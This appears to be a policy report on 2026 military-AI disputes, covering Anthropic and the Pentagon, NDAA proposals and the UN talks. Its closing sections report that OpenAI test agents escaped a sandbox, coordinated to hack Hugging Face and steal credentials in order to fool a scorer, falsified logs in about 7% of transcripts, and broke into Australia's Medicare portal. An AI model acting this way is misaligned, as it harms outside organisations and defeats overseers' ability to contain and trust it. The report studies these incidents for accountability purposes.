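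This leaves the meaning of "all lawful uses" mostly to the department. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* repeats the statement). If he meant it, Anthropic's two limits would have ruled out little that the department wanted to do.

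The law treats the two refused uses differently. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions, so Parnell's statement about them describes a preference that his superiors can change. Surveillance is more complicated. Suppose an agency lawfully holds separate records of people's travel, purchases and public posts. No analyst has time to combine them for millions of people, but a model could. Amodei thought the law had left open questions like whether this is illegal mass surveillance or a lawful search of existing files.

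The government's own arguments also give some support to Anthropic's claim about reliability. *Judge* (Huamani 2026) reports that government lawyers told Lin in July that a hostile supplier could hide something in a model, because models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would hardware. But if testing can't reliably detect a hidden fault, it can't rule out an accidental one either. The department therefore can't easily argue that models are too opaque to buy from a critic while also holding that it understands them well enough to use them in a kill chain.

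### What a rival agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic. Its published terms look similar to the ones the Pentagon had rejected. In a statement of principles dated 8 July, the company said its contracts prohibit use for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

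If the limits bind the department, it gave OpenAI what it had punished Anthropic for requesting, and its objection to a supplier's "veto" was never absolute. But if they only repeat existing law and policy, or leave the department to interpret them, they give little protection once the policy changes. Amodei took the second view, calling the agreed safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. He was criticising a competitor, so his judgement alone doesn't establish that the limits are weak.

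The summary of the terms doesn't make clear whether a model that ranks targets for a drone boat is "directing" an autonomous weapon if other software fires the missile. OpenAI would also need some way to learn about a breach. Any company's written ban has the same weakness when its model runs on a closed network.

In June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems (Tech Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*). As of September, it expected to finish moving all classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The refusal made the department spend months replacing Claude during a war, but didn't stop it from using AI for any purpose.

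### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's argument is partly about democracy. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces within legal limits set by Congress and the courts, but nobody elected Amodei. After the April ruling, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company".

The dispute is also about practical dependence. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. A commander under attack shouldn't have to call a supplier. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but offering exceptions can look like claiming the right to approve operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts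 that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the August ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates by keeping control over lawful uses.

Subcontracting makes the problem worse. If a weapons maker builds Claude into a product, Anthropic's limits come with it, and the department may not notice until it wants to do something they forbid. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview in which Michael said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record, so he was either describing other terms or overstating the dispute. His general point still holds for contractors whose products might have to use Claude in a forbidden way.

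Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". A manufacturer that knows its brakes fail in the cold has good reason not to sell them for Arctic trucks, even if the buyer is a government and the sale is legal. Similarly, Anthropic knows things about Claude that a buyer doesn't, and the evidence that AI agents can behave erratically makes its caution reasonable.

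The two positions are mostly compatible, since the government can decide how to fight while a company decides what to sell. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. The remaining dispute is over what the government may do to a company beyond refusing to buy from it. Keeping Claude out of weapons contracts is easy to justify if the department wants tools without restrictions. It is much harder to justify Hegseth's order barring military suppliers from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority to issue it.

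Anthropic's choice of limits also deserves scrutiny. It refused to let Claude power autonomous weapons but allowed its use in systems that recommend targets to a person. That limit would not have prevented the hypothetical clinic strike, because a captain formally approved the target.

### Does a refusal hold the military accountable?

A supplier's refusal gives it some control over future use, but doesn't create accountability in Bovens's sense, because the department doesn't owe Anthropic an explanation of any strike. A supplier that can't see prompts would also seldom know which strike to ask about.

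The standard a supplier enforces is also private. Anthropic and the department negotiated the usage policy between themselves, and Anthropic dropped most of it under pressure from the department. It could have dropped the remaining two limits without asking the public. Its only sanction was to end the relationship, and a competitor could then take the contract.

A refusal would be harder to get around if all the leading developers insisted on the same limits. The department could still use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, though that model might be weaker. The department might also use the Defense Production Act to compel supply. If a joint refusal worked, a handful of companies would be setting military policy, which would strengthen Blanche's objection.

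Refusing a term can also be expensive for a developer. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The August ruling protects a company that criticises the government in public, but the D.C. decision lets the department exclude a supplier for refusing a term, without having to show hostile intent. A smaller developer that depends on defence work would probably accept the clause.

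The refusal contributed to accountability mainly through the publicity it caused. Without it, "all lawful uses" might have remained an obscure phrase in procurement contracts. The lawsuits made officials explain part of their reasoning to judges, and made emails and an internal memo public. They also drew in former security officials and employees of rival developers, and led members of Congress to propose legislation. But the judges were examining how the department had treated a supplier, so they had no reason to examine what it had done with Claude in Iran.

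## Can legislatures and treaties restrict military AI?

Anthropic's limits on Claude could bind the Pentagon only as long as it wanted to use Claude. A law would apply whichever supplier the Pentagon used, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive it. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, so the most detailed proposals are in the US Congress. The main attempt at a treaty is a series of UN talks in Geneva.

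### How Congress can bind the armed forces

The US Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces and decide what they may spend. The yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets defence policy, and a separate appropriations act provides the money. The president can veto either, but Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, as it did when Trump vetoed the NDAA for fiscal 2021.

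A ban is the simplest way to restrict military AI, but its wording matters. According to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in the president's nuclear decisions. This states what Congress wants but forbids nothing. In a ban, Congress would write that the defence secretary "may not" use AI in a given way.

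Congress can also attach conditions to money, and it often chooses money that affects officials personally. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's current bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. One section of that bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), limits the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress gets a briefing on a laboratory project. Two others limit travel by the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael.

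A reporting duty makes the Pentagon tell Congress what it has done. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the fiscal 2026 act requires the department to report any waiver of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to the defence committees, with the reason and expected duration. So the committees should now learn of waivers that the public may never hear about. A certification duty is stricter, since a named official must vouch for a system before troops can receive it.

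Hearings come closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, because members of Congress can question officials directly and demand documents with a subpoena.

Congress has a harder time when officials ignore it. In 2014 the Obama administration moved five Taliban detainees out of Guantánamo Bay without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. GAO found that the Department of Defense had broken the notice requirement and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress hasn't made available. Nobody was prosecuted. The Justice Department, which is also part of the executive branch, decides whether to bring such prosecutions and most cases against people who defy a congressional subpoena. Courts rarely let individual members of Congress sue over a president's failure to obey a law.

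That leaves mostly political sanctions. Congress can cut next year's budget, and the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. These are severe penalties for a minor breach such as a late report, so officials can probably commit one without being punished.

### The rules in the Senate's defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA by 18 votes to 9. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's AI rules largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee also adopted substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat and a former Navy combat pilot. The Republican majority accepted the rules, perhaps because they also direct the department to "maximize uses" of AI.

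The two source bills, both from the U.S. Senate, are the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Coons and Reed, and the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, from Kelly.

| | Coons–Reed bill | Kelly bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibition | No AI in the decision to launch a nuclear weapon; no monitoring or targeting of people in the US without a warrant or other legal basis; no lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No fielding of a weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision until a testing official certifies it |
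| Exceptions | Several kinds of system escape the reviews, including supervised defences against incoming attacks, non-lethal cyber tools, mines and systems that aren't weapons | Weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision |
| Waiver | The under secretary for research and engineering can postpone an updated legal review during a conflict or for a "compelling national interest" | None |
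| Who checks | The same under secretary reviews each system before development and before fielding; the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees testing | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
| What Congress receives | A yearly report until 2037 | Reports and classified briefings twice a year |

The ban on lethal force depends on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Directive 3000.09 also uses but never defines. The Coons–Reed bill's apparent definition of the phrase sets out two levels of risk. At Level 1, a failure of the weapon would pose little or no risk to human life, and at Level 2 it would pose a moderate to high risk. The bill doesn't say how much judgment a person has to exercise at either level.

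The committee's version partly fills this gap with design requirements like those in Kelly's bill. According to the Arms Control Association, people must be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system must keep records of its target data and logic.

The surveillance ban is narrower than it sounds. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) says the draft would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the US. But the Coons–Reed bill makes an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Amodei worried about surveillance that existing law may permit because it was written without AI in mind, and this exception would exempt most of that surveillance from the ban.

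The choice of reviewer is also awkward because Michael, the current under secretary for research and engineering, wants the department to use more AI. The under secretary would approve each system and could waive the updated legal review. A waiver could last more than a year, and the bill sets no maximum. It could also apply during a real conflict, when a mistaken legal review would do the most harm.

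One exception gives congressional committees a veto that courts may strike down. After a review, the defence secretary can exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if he finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. He must notify the defence committees, and any of them can block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. But in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held that Congress can't overrule an executive decision without passing a bill and presenting it to the president. An administration could therefore argue that one committee's objection has no legal force.

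Kelly's certificate looks harder to avoid, since the official who issues it runs the Pentagon's testing office and doesn't develop the weapon. The bill also requires an independent team to try to jam and deceive the weapon. But Hegseth has cut the testing office's staff, and the Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds. An overstretched office would have to delay weapons or certify them after a superficial review.

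On 5 June, shortly before the committee voted, Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's amendment would effectively override this order by blocking the removal of humans from the kill chain. A statute does prevail over a presidential memorandum. But Kelly's stand-alone bill would slow the removal of humans more than block it, because it requires operators to be able to supervise and stop a weapon only "when appropriate given system design" and doesn't require anyone to approve individual attacks.

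The most useful part of Kelly's bill may be its central record of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. The record would include cases where an AI system picked a target against orders but nobody attacked it. Over time this would show how often the systems are wrong, which Hegseth's strategy memo doesn't require anyone to measure. Operators could also report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal. The committee adopted a repository of this kind, though the public wouldn't see most of its contents.

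### What the House proposed

The House version relies more on the department to regulate itself. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, the bill updates Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons but doesn't strengthen the requirements for human oversight. The group's poll found that 75% of Americans want meaningful human judgment in decisions about lethal force. The poll doesn't help much in choosing between the bills, because Pentagon officials say they want human judgment too.

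A House provision would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, said that the Pentagon had used many decision-support systems to plan strikes in Iran, and that the provision would require "some kind of governance" for them. The Pentagon would still write the exceptions and waivers itself.

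The House also wants a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The same bill would create a framework to get new models into use faster. The two aims are compatible only if somebody has the authority to slow a deployment when the incident reports are bad.

### A targeting agent and a drone boat

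Kelly's certification rule gives very different results for two invented systems from earlier sections, the drone boat and the agent that recommended the clinic as a target.

Kelly defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The boat clearly meets this definition. If it works without supervision, the navy can't field it until the testing director certifies it, and must retest it after a significant software update.

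The navy could try to avoid this by assigning one officer to watch 30 boats on a screen. It would then claim that the boats are under human supervision and don't need a certificate, even though one person can't follow 30 boats closely. Another bill in the U.S. Congress addresses this by defining autonomous weapons to include weapons that a human supervisor can override.

The targeting agent doesn't need a certificate, because it doesn't attack anything and the captain formally chose the target. But it falls under Kelly's more general duties, which apply to any "artificial intelligence capability". The army would have to keep records of target data, the agent's "decision logic" and the captain's actions. An inquiry could then request the records of the two conflicting database entries and of the eight seconds the captain spent on them. However, the army has to keep these records only "to the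 maximum extent practicable", and an inquiry would use them only after the clinic had been destroyed.

Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Coons–Reed bill covers the agent. The bill requires a review of AI capabilities as well as weapons, which suggests that it does. But its exceptions include "systems that are not weapon systems". If that exception applies to the agent, the bill doesn't require anyone to review it.

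The *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Adam Schiff, addresses such software more directly. It covers AI that can "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets" and would require rules on which individuals are accountable. It would apply to an agent only if the agent counted as part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system.

Just Security points out that autonomous weapons get much of the public attention but are only one of the military uses of AI that may affect civilians. The Minab strike supports this, since people formally approved the target. Although the House's instruction to regulate target selection bans nothing, it could do more good in such a case than a Senate certificate for drones.

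### Rules for software that keeps changing

In October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called for "robust guardrails" in the NDAA to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations (Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). How well guardrails work depends largely on whether they suit the technology. Established tests don't suit AI agents well, so Richard and colleagues want approvals to cover narrow missions and to expire.

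Approvals under the Coons–Reed bill expire after three years. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their release, so one approval could outlast several generations of models. An approval also covers any "substantially similar variant". If the army replaced the model inside its targeting software, it would probably argue that the software was still substantially similar because the screens and databases were the same. But a different model can make different mistakes, as Drinkall's simulated crises showed. Kelly's requirement to retest after a significant update is better on this point.

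Some of the bill's language also seems suited to an older kind of software. The bill calls for new tests after changes to the "state transition matrix", a table of every condition a system can be in and what moves it from one to another. Engineers can write such a table for a torpedo that is waiting, searching or attacking, but not for a language model that plans its own steps and stores information from earlier sessions.

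A law written for modern models could require a new test whenever the army changes the model or gives it another tool. It could require repeated runs of the same task, because one run reveals little about an agent that behaves inconsistently. It could also require the software itself to block certain actions, so that compliance doesn't depend on how the model interprets an instruction.

If Congress writes all this into statute, though, the details may be out of date before the next NDAA. Kelly's bill sensibly addresses this by requiring the testing office to publish standards within 18 months, including benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines work together. This again depends on the office having enough people who understand the technology.

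### Would limits help China?

The best argument against strict limits is that they could weaken deterrence. If China attacked Taiwan and jammed the radio links of American drones, drones that need an officer's approval for each attack would be useless, while autonomous ones could continue. Beijing would have less reason to fear the American response if it expected the drones to fail, so a ban could make war more likely. A one-sided ban also gives China no reason to limit its own weapons.

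According to WCBM, a radio station, a senior defence official told Reuters that overly strict limits on AI contracts could "threaten military missions" and that the Pentagon needs flexible access to keep up with China and Russia. The Senate Appropriations Committee is also concerned about speed. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it names China first among increasingly aligned adversaries and criticises the "lagging pace" at which the US buys innovative technologies.

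This is a good reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, but neither Senate bill does that. Both allow supervised systems that shoot down incoming threats, where there is least time for a human decision. The military could still use the drone boat in war once it was certified. Kelly's bill requires tests under jamming, and a drone that attacks the wrong ships when jammed is a weak deterrent. The main drawback is delay, and an understaffed testing office could make the delay long.

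The argument is much weaker for planned strikes on buildings. When an army has an hour to choose targets, not checking a recent photograph doesn't make it safer from China. The argument is weaker still for nuclear launch, because Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control that decision.

### Where the bill stands, and what the election changes

The House passed its NDAA on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, mostly along party lines, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A week earlier, a motion to begin debate on the Senate's bill got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, because Democrats objected to the Iran war and the total spending. Kelly had already voted against the bill in committee, despite his own amendment, saying that Congress couldn't write the administration "another blank check".

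The Center for American Progress was still asking Congress to add guardrails on 22 October. The defense appropriations bill for the fiscal year that began on 1 October was still a committee draft in mid-November (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026)).

None of the proposed AI rules will bind the Pentagon unless both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law. The House and Senate normally negotiate that text in private, and they often drop provisions that appear in only one version. Incident reporting is more likely to survive than the Senate's bans because both versions contain some form of it. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its supporters have to start again.

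On that day the Democratic majorities elected in November take office. Their biggest new power over the Pentagon will be control of the committees, which lets them call Hegseth to a hearing on Minab, subpoena the investigation report and ask for every reported waiver of Directive 3000.09. Democrats, who wrote most of the bills on military AI, will also write the first draft of the next NDAA.

Democrats will find it harder to pass a law, because Trump can veto it and an override would need many Republican votes. Senate Republicans can also block debate with 41 votes, as Democrats did in July. Waiting therefore may not get Democrats who want binding rules a better text than the one a Republican-led committee accepted in June.

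A new committee or report also needs staff. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the fiscal 2026 act created a Pentagon steering committee on AI without dedicated staff or budget. Its busy members may delegate the work to people with less authority, who could satisfy Congress with a report and put off the difficult questions.

### The talks in Geneva

An international treaty would partly address the China objection, because it could restrict several armed forces at once. States have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

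States have blocked negotiations on binding rules more than once. At the 2021 review conference, most states wanted to negotiate such rules, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which got little support.

Government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons before the next review conference, in November 2026, but had not decided whether it would be binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots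 End Without Binding Agreement*).

The talks ran through the night and ended on the morning of 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument over the next two years. The experts can recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)).

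Nakamitsu's description is defensible, since the states now have a mandate to write something. But the governments that object to a binding protocol can block it again in 2028 under the same consensus rule. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that advocacy groups put most of the blame for this year's obstruction on Russia. Ukraine, which is fighting Russia with large numbers of drones, supported or was willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This weakens the argument that only countries at peace can accept such rules.

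The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single government can block it. In 2023 more than 160 states backed a resolution on the risks of autonomous weapons, according to Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*. In October 2026, 163 states on its First Committee went further and called for the negotiation of an instrument. But these resolutions don't bind anyone. A state can also vote for "an instrument" without wanting a binding one, which may be why only around 100 states supported binding rules in Geneva.

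Governments have also signed nonbinding declarations. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on responsible military use of AI, which calls on states to test their systems properly and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. Human Rights Watch thinks voluntary measures make it easier for autonomous weapons to spread. Auditors or journalists can quote the promises governments make in these declarations, but a government that breaks one faces no legal consequence.

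States that want a treaty could leave the consensus process, as states did for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. They could then write stronger rules, but these would bind only the countries that joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban.

### Ban some weapons and regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. According to Anews, the ICRC's version would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people. States could keep other autonomous weapons under restrictions, which might include limits on the kinds of target and on where and how long the weapon operates, and a requirement that a person be able to stop it.

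Under this proposal, a drone that searches a town for people carrying rifles would be illegal. The drone boat might be legal if it attacks only warships, stays in an area without civilian traffic and switches itself off after 12 hours. The clinic-targeting agent would probably fall outside both sets of rules, since people carry out the attack.

It is less clear how unpredictable a weapon has to be before the ban applies, since every weapon fails sometimes. A boat that reliably misidentifies one type of ferry could be safer than one whose mistakes are fewer but random, because the navy can keep the first away from ferry routes. A treaty that bans "unpredictable" weapons without a test for predictability would let each government declare its own weapons predictable enough.

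Opponents say the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute told Fox News that some regulation will be necessary, but that international rules can have lasting unintended effects on national sovereignty. She said existing law should govern if it is sufficient. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks but doesn't specify how much testing or human control an autonomous weapon needs. The two-tier proposal would at least require governments to answer that question.

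China is hard to place in either camp. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among the 40 countries calling for new law, with the qualification "on use only". A ban on use alone would let China build and store autonomous weapons, and other governments would have to trust it not to use them in a war.

### Why compliance is hard to check

Limits on autonomy are harder to verify than limits on missile silos, which satellites can count, or nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh, because autonomy is mostly a matter of software. Suppose a treaty requires drone boats to ask an officer before firing. An inspector could visit the port and see that the setting is on, but the navy could later switch it off on every boat with one update, with no visible change to the boats.

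To check compliance properly, inspectors would need the code, the model and a record of every update. No navy wants to share these, because an enemy could use them to find weaknesses. Even with full access, inspectors, like the Pentagon's own testers, couldn't predict a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

Evidence from the battlefield is limited too. A captured drone may contain the cameras and chips it needs to pick its own targets, but that doesn't show whether it did so in a particular attack. Anews notes that publicly available information often doesn't establish how involved a human was.

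Sealed records could help. Each time the boat fires, it would write a log and send a short mathematical fingerprint of it to an international body. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, but any later change to the log would produce a different fingerprint. If a fishing boat sinks, investigators could ask the navy for the log and use the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered it. This wouldn't prove that the original log was accurate or that the boat recorded every attack. The navy would also have to agree to hand over the log, because the convention has no court that could compel it to.

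Treaty rules are easier to check when they cover things outsiders can see. Investigators can often tell from wreckage and victims whether a weapon was targeting people or vehicles, and they can see where it was operating, but they can't see whether an officer exercised "meaningful" control. States have largely kept to the convention's ban on blinding lasers, even though it has no inspectors. But few armies ever wanted those lasers as much as they now want autonomous drones.

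## What happened when companies' AI agents broke into other people's systems?

In 2026, AI agents that some companies were training or testing broke into the systems of outside organisations. Much of what anyone knows about the break-ins comes from the companies themselves, because they keep the records of what their agents do. Each company was both developer and deployer, so it couldn't blame a customer for giving the agents too much access.

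### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a US company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it also sells, and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and relied on a closed environment to contain them. The agents got out through flaws in a software service that OpenAI had provided inside that environment.

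OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure, downloaded four private code repositories and took login credentials. In a few cases they copied private data into public datasets. They also misused a customer's application at Modal, a cloud provider, and a user's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name.

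In early coverage, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), reached a slightly different conclusion about the attack's aim in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, which they could pass only by cheating.

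OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of the work assignments on the board. Some agents joined even though they noted in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but at least one called the activity malicious and stayed out.

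Because 700 agents took part, an investigator can't trace the attack to a single decision by one of them. But they all belonged to OpenAI, so this is a less serious problem than it would be if each had a different owner. It is more useful to ask what OpenAI's staff knew and did.

### The warnings before the attack

By 26 May an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the same kind of security test. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

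Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have prompted an earlier response.

Although OpenAI could hardly have predicted that the agents would pick Hugging Face, it knew by 5 July that agents in this test had taken over one of its own systems, and it restarted the test two days later. An inquiry could reasonably ask who approved the restart and what they had read. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't yet understand the significance of the message board, although other staff had seen it. This is an example of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, because one team noticed the behaviour, another judged it harmless, and the people in charge of the response didn't have all the information.

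Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later another alert led OpenAI to investigate its test environment, and it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform. OpenAI learned that it was the attacker when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked some of them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have identified the attacker without OpenAI's help.

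OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July, one day after making the connection. That was fast, but the delay looks longer if counted from May. Agents in OpenAI's training runs had been using other people's Hugging Face login tokens since 13 May, and OpenAI found token use on 26 May. It says it has no evidence linking that use to the July attack, but Hugging Face would presumably still have wanted to know about it.

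### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They read from a collection of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

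OpenAI set the scope of the independent report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The researchers say the period officially began on 26 June, but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents, how OpenAI had investigated, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The independent report therefore says a lot about why agents joined the attack but very little about why people ignored the alerts, so the public has only OpenAI's account of why that happened.

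OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models to run agents that helped them read the transcripts. They describe those agents as often unreliable. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about the text, though they stand by their findings.

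In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent had falsified the record to show a different command from the one it had run. The changes were small, and the agents made them to fool a check that OpenAI hadn't built into the scorer. But logs are the main way to trace what an agent did, so an investigator needs at least one copy that the agent can't alter.

One reader, commenting on a LessWrong copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The reader wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and thought the law should require it for serious incidents. METR has since called for independent investigations that go further than its own. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these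 would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI gave the three researchers much more than it had to, and they improved the public account of what the agents were trying to do. But they could ask only about matters that OpenAI had agreed to discuss, and OpenAI would have faced no consequences if they had found its answers poor, so they weren't a forum in Bovens's sense.

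### The Medicare portal

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. On 18 June US time (early 19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

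| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the break-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the security flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |

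OpenAI found the incident when it searched the records of billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It waited about four weeks before telling anyone in Australia, and sent its message to an inbox where the public reports security problems. Services Australia's staff took a day and a half to see it. The government can fairly complain about the first 83 days, but its own agencies took another nine days to tell the Prime Minister's office.

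OpenAI wrote in its email that the model had read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the model saw patient records or personal information, or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor.

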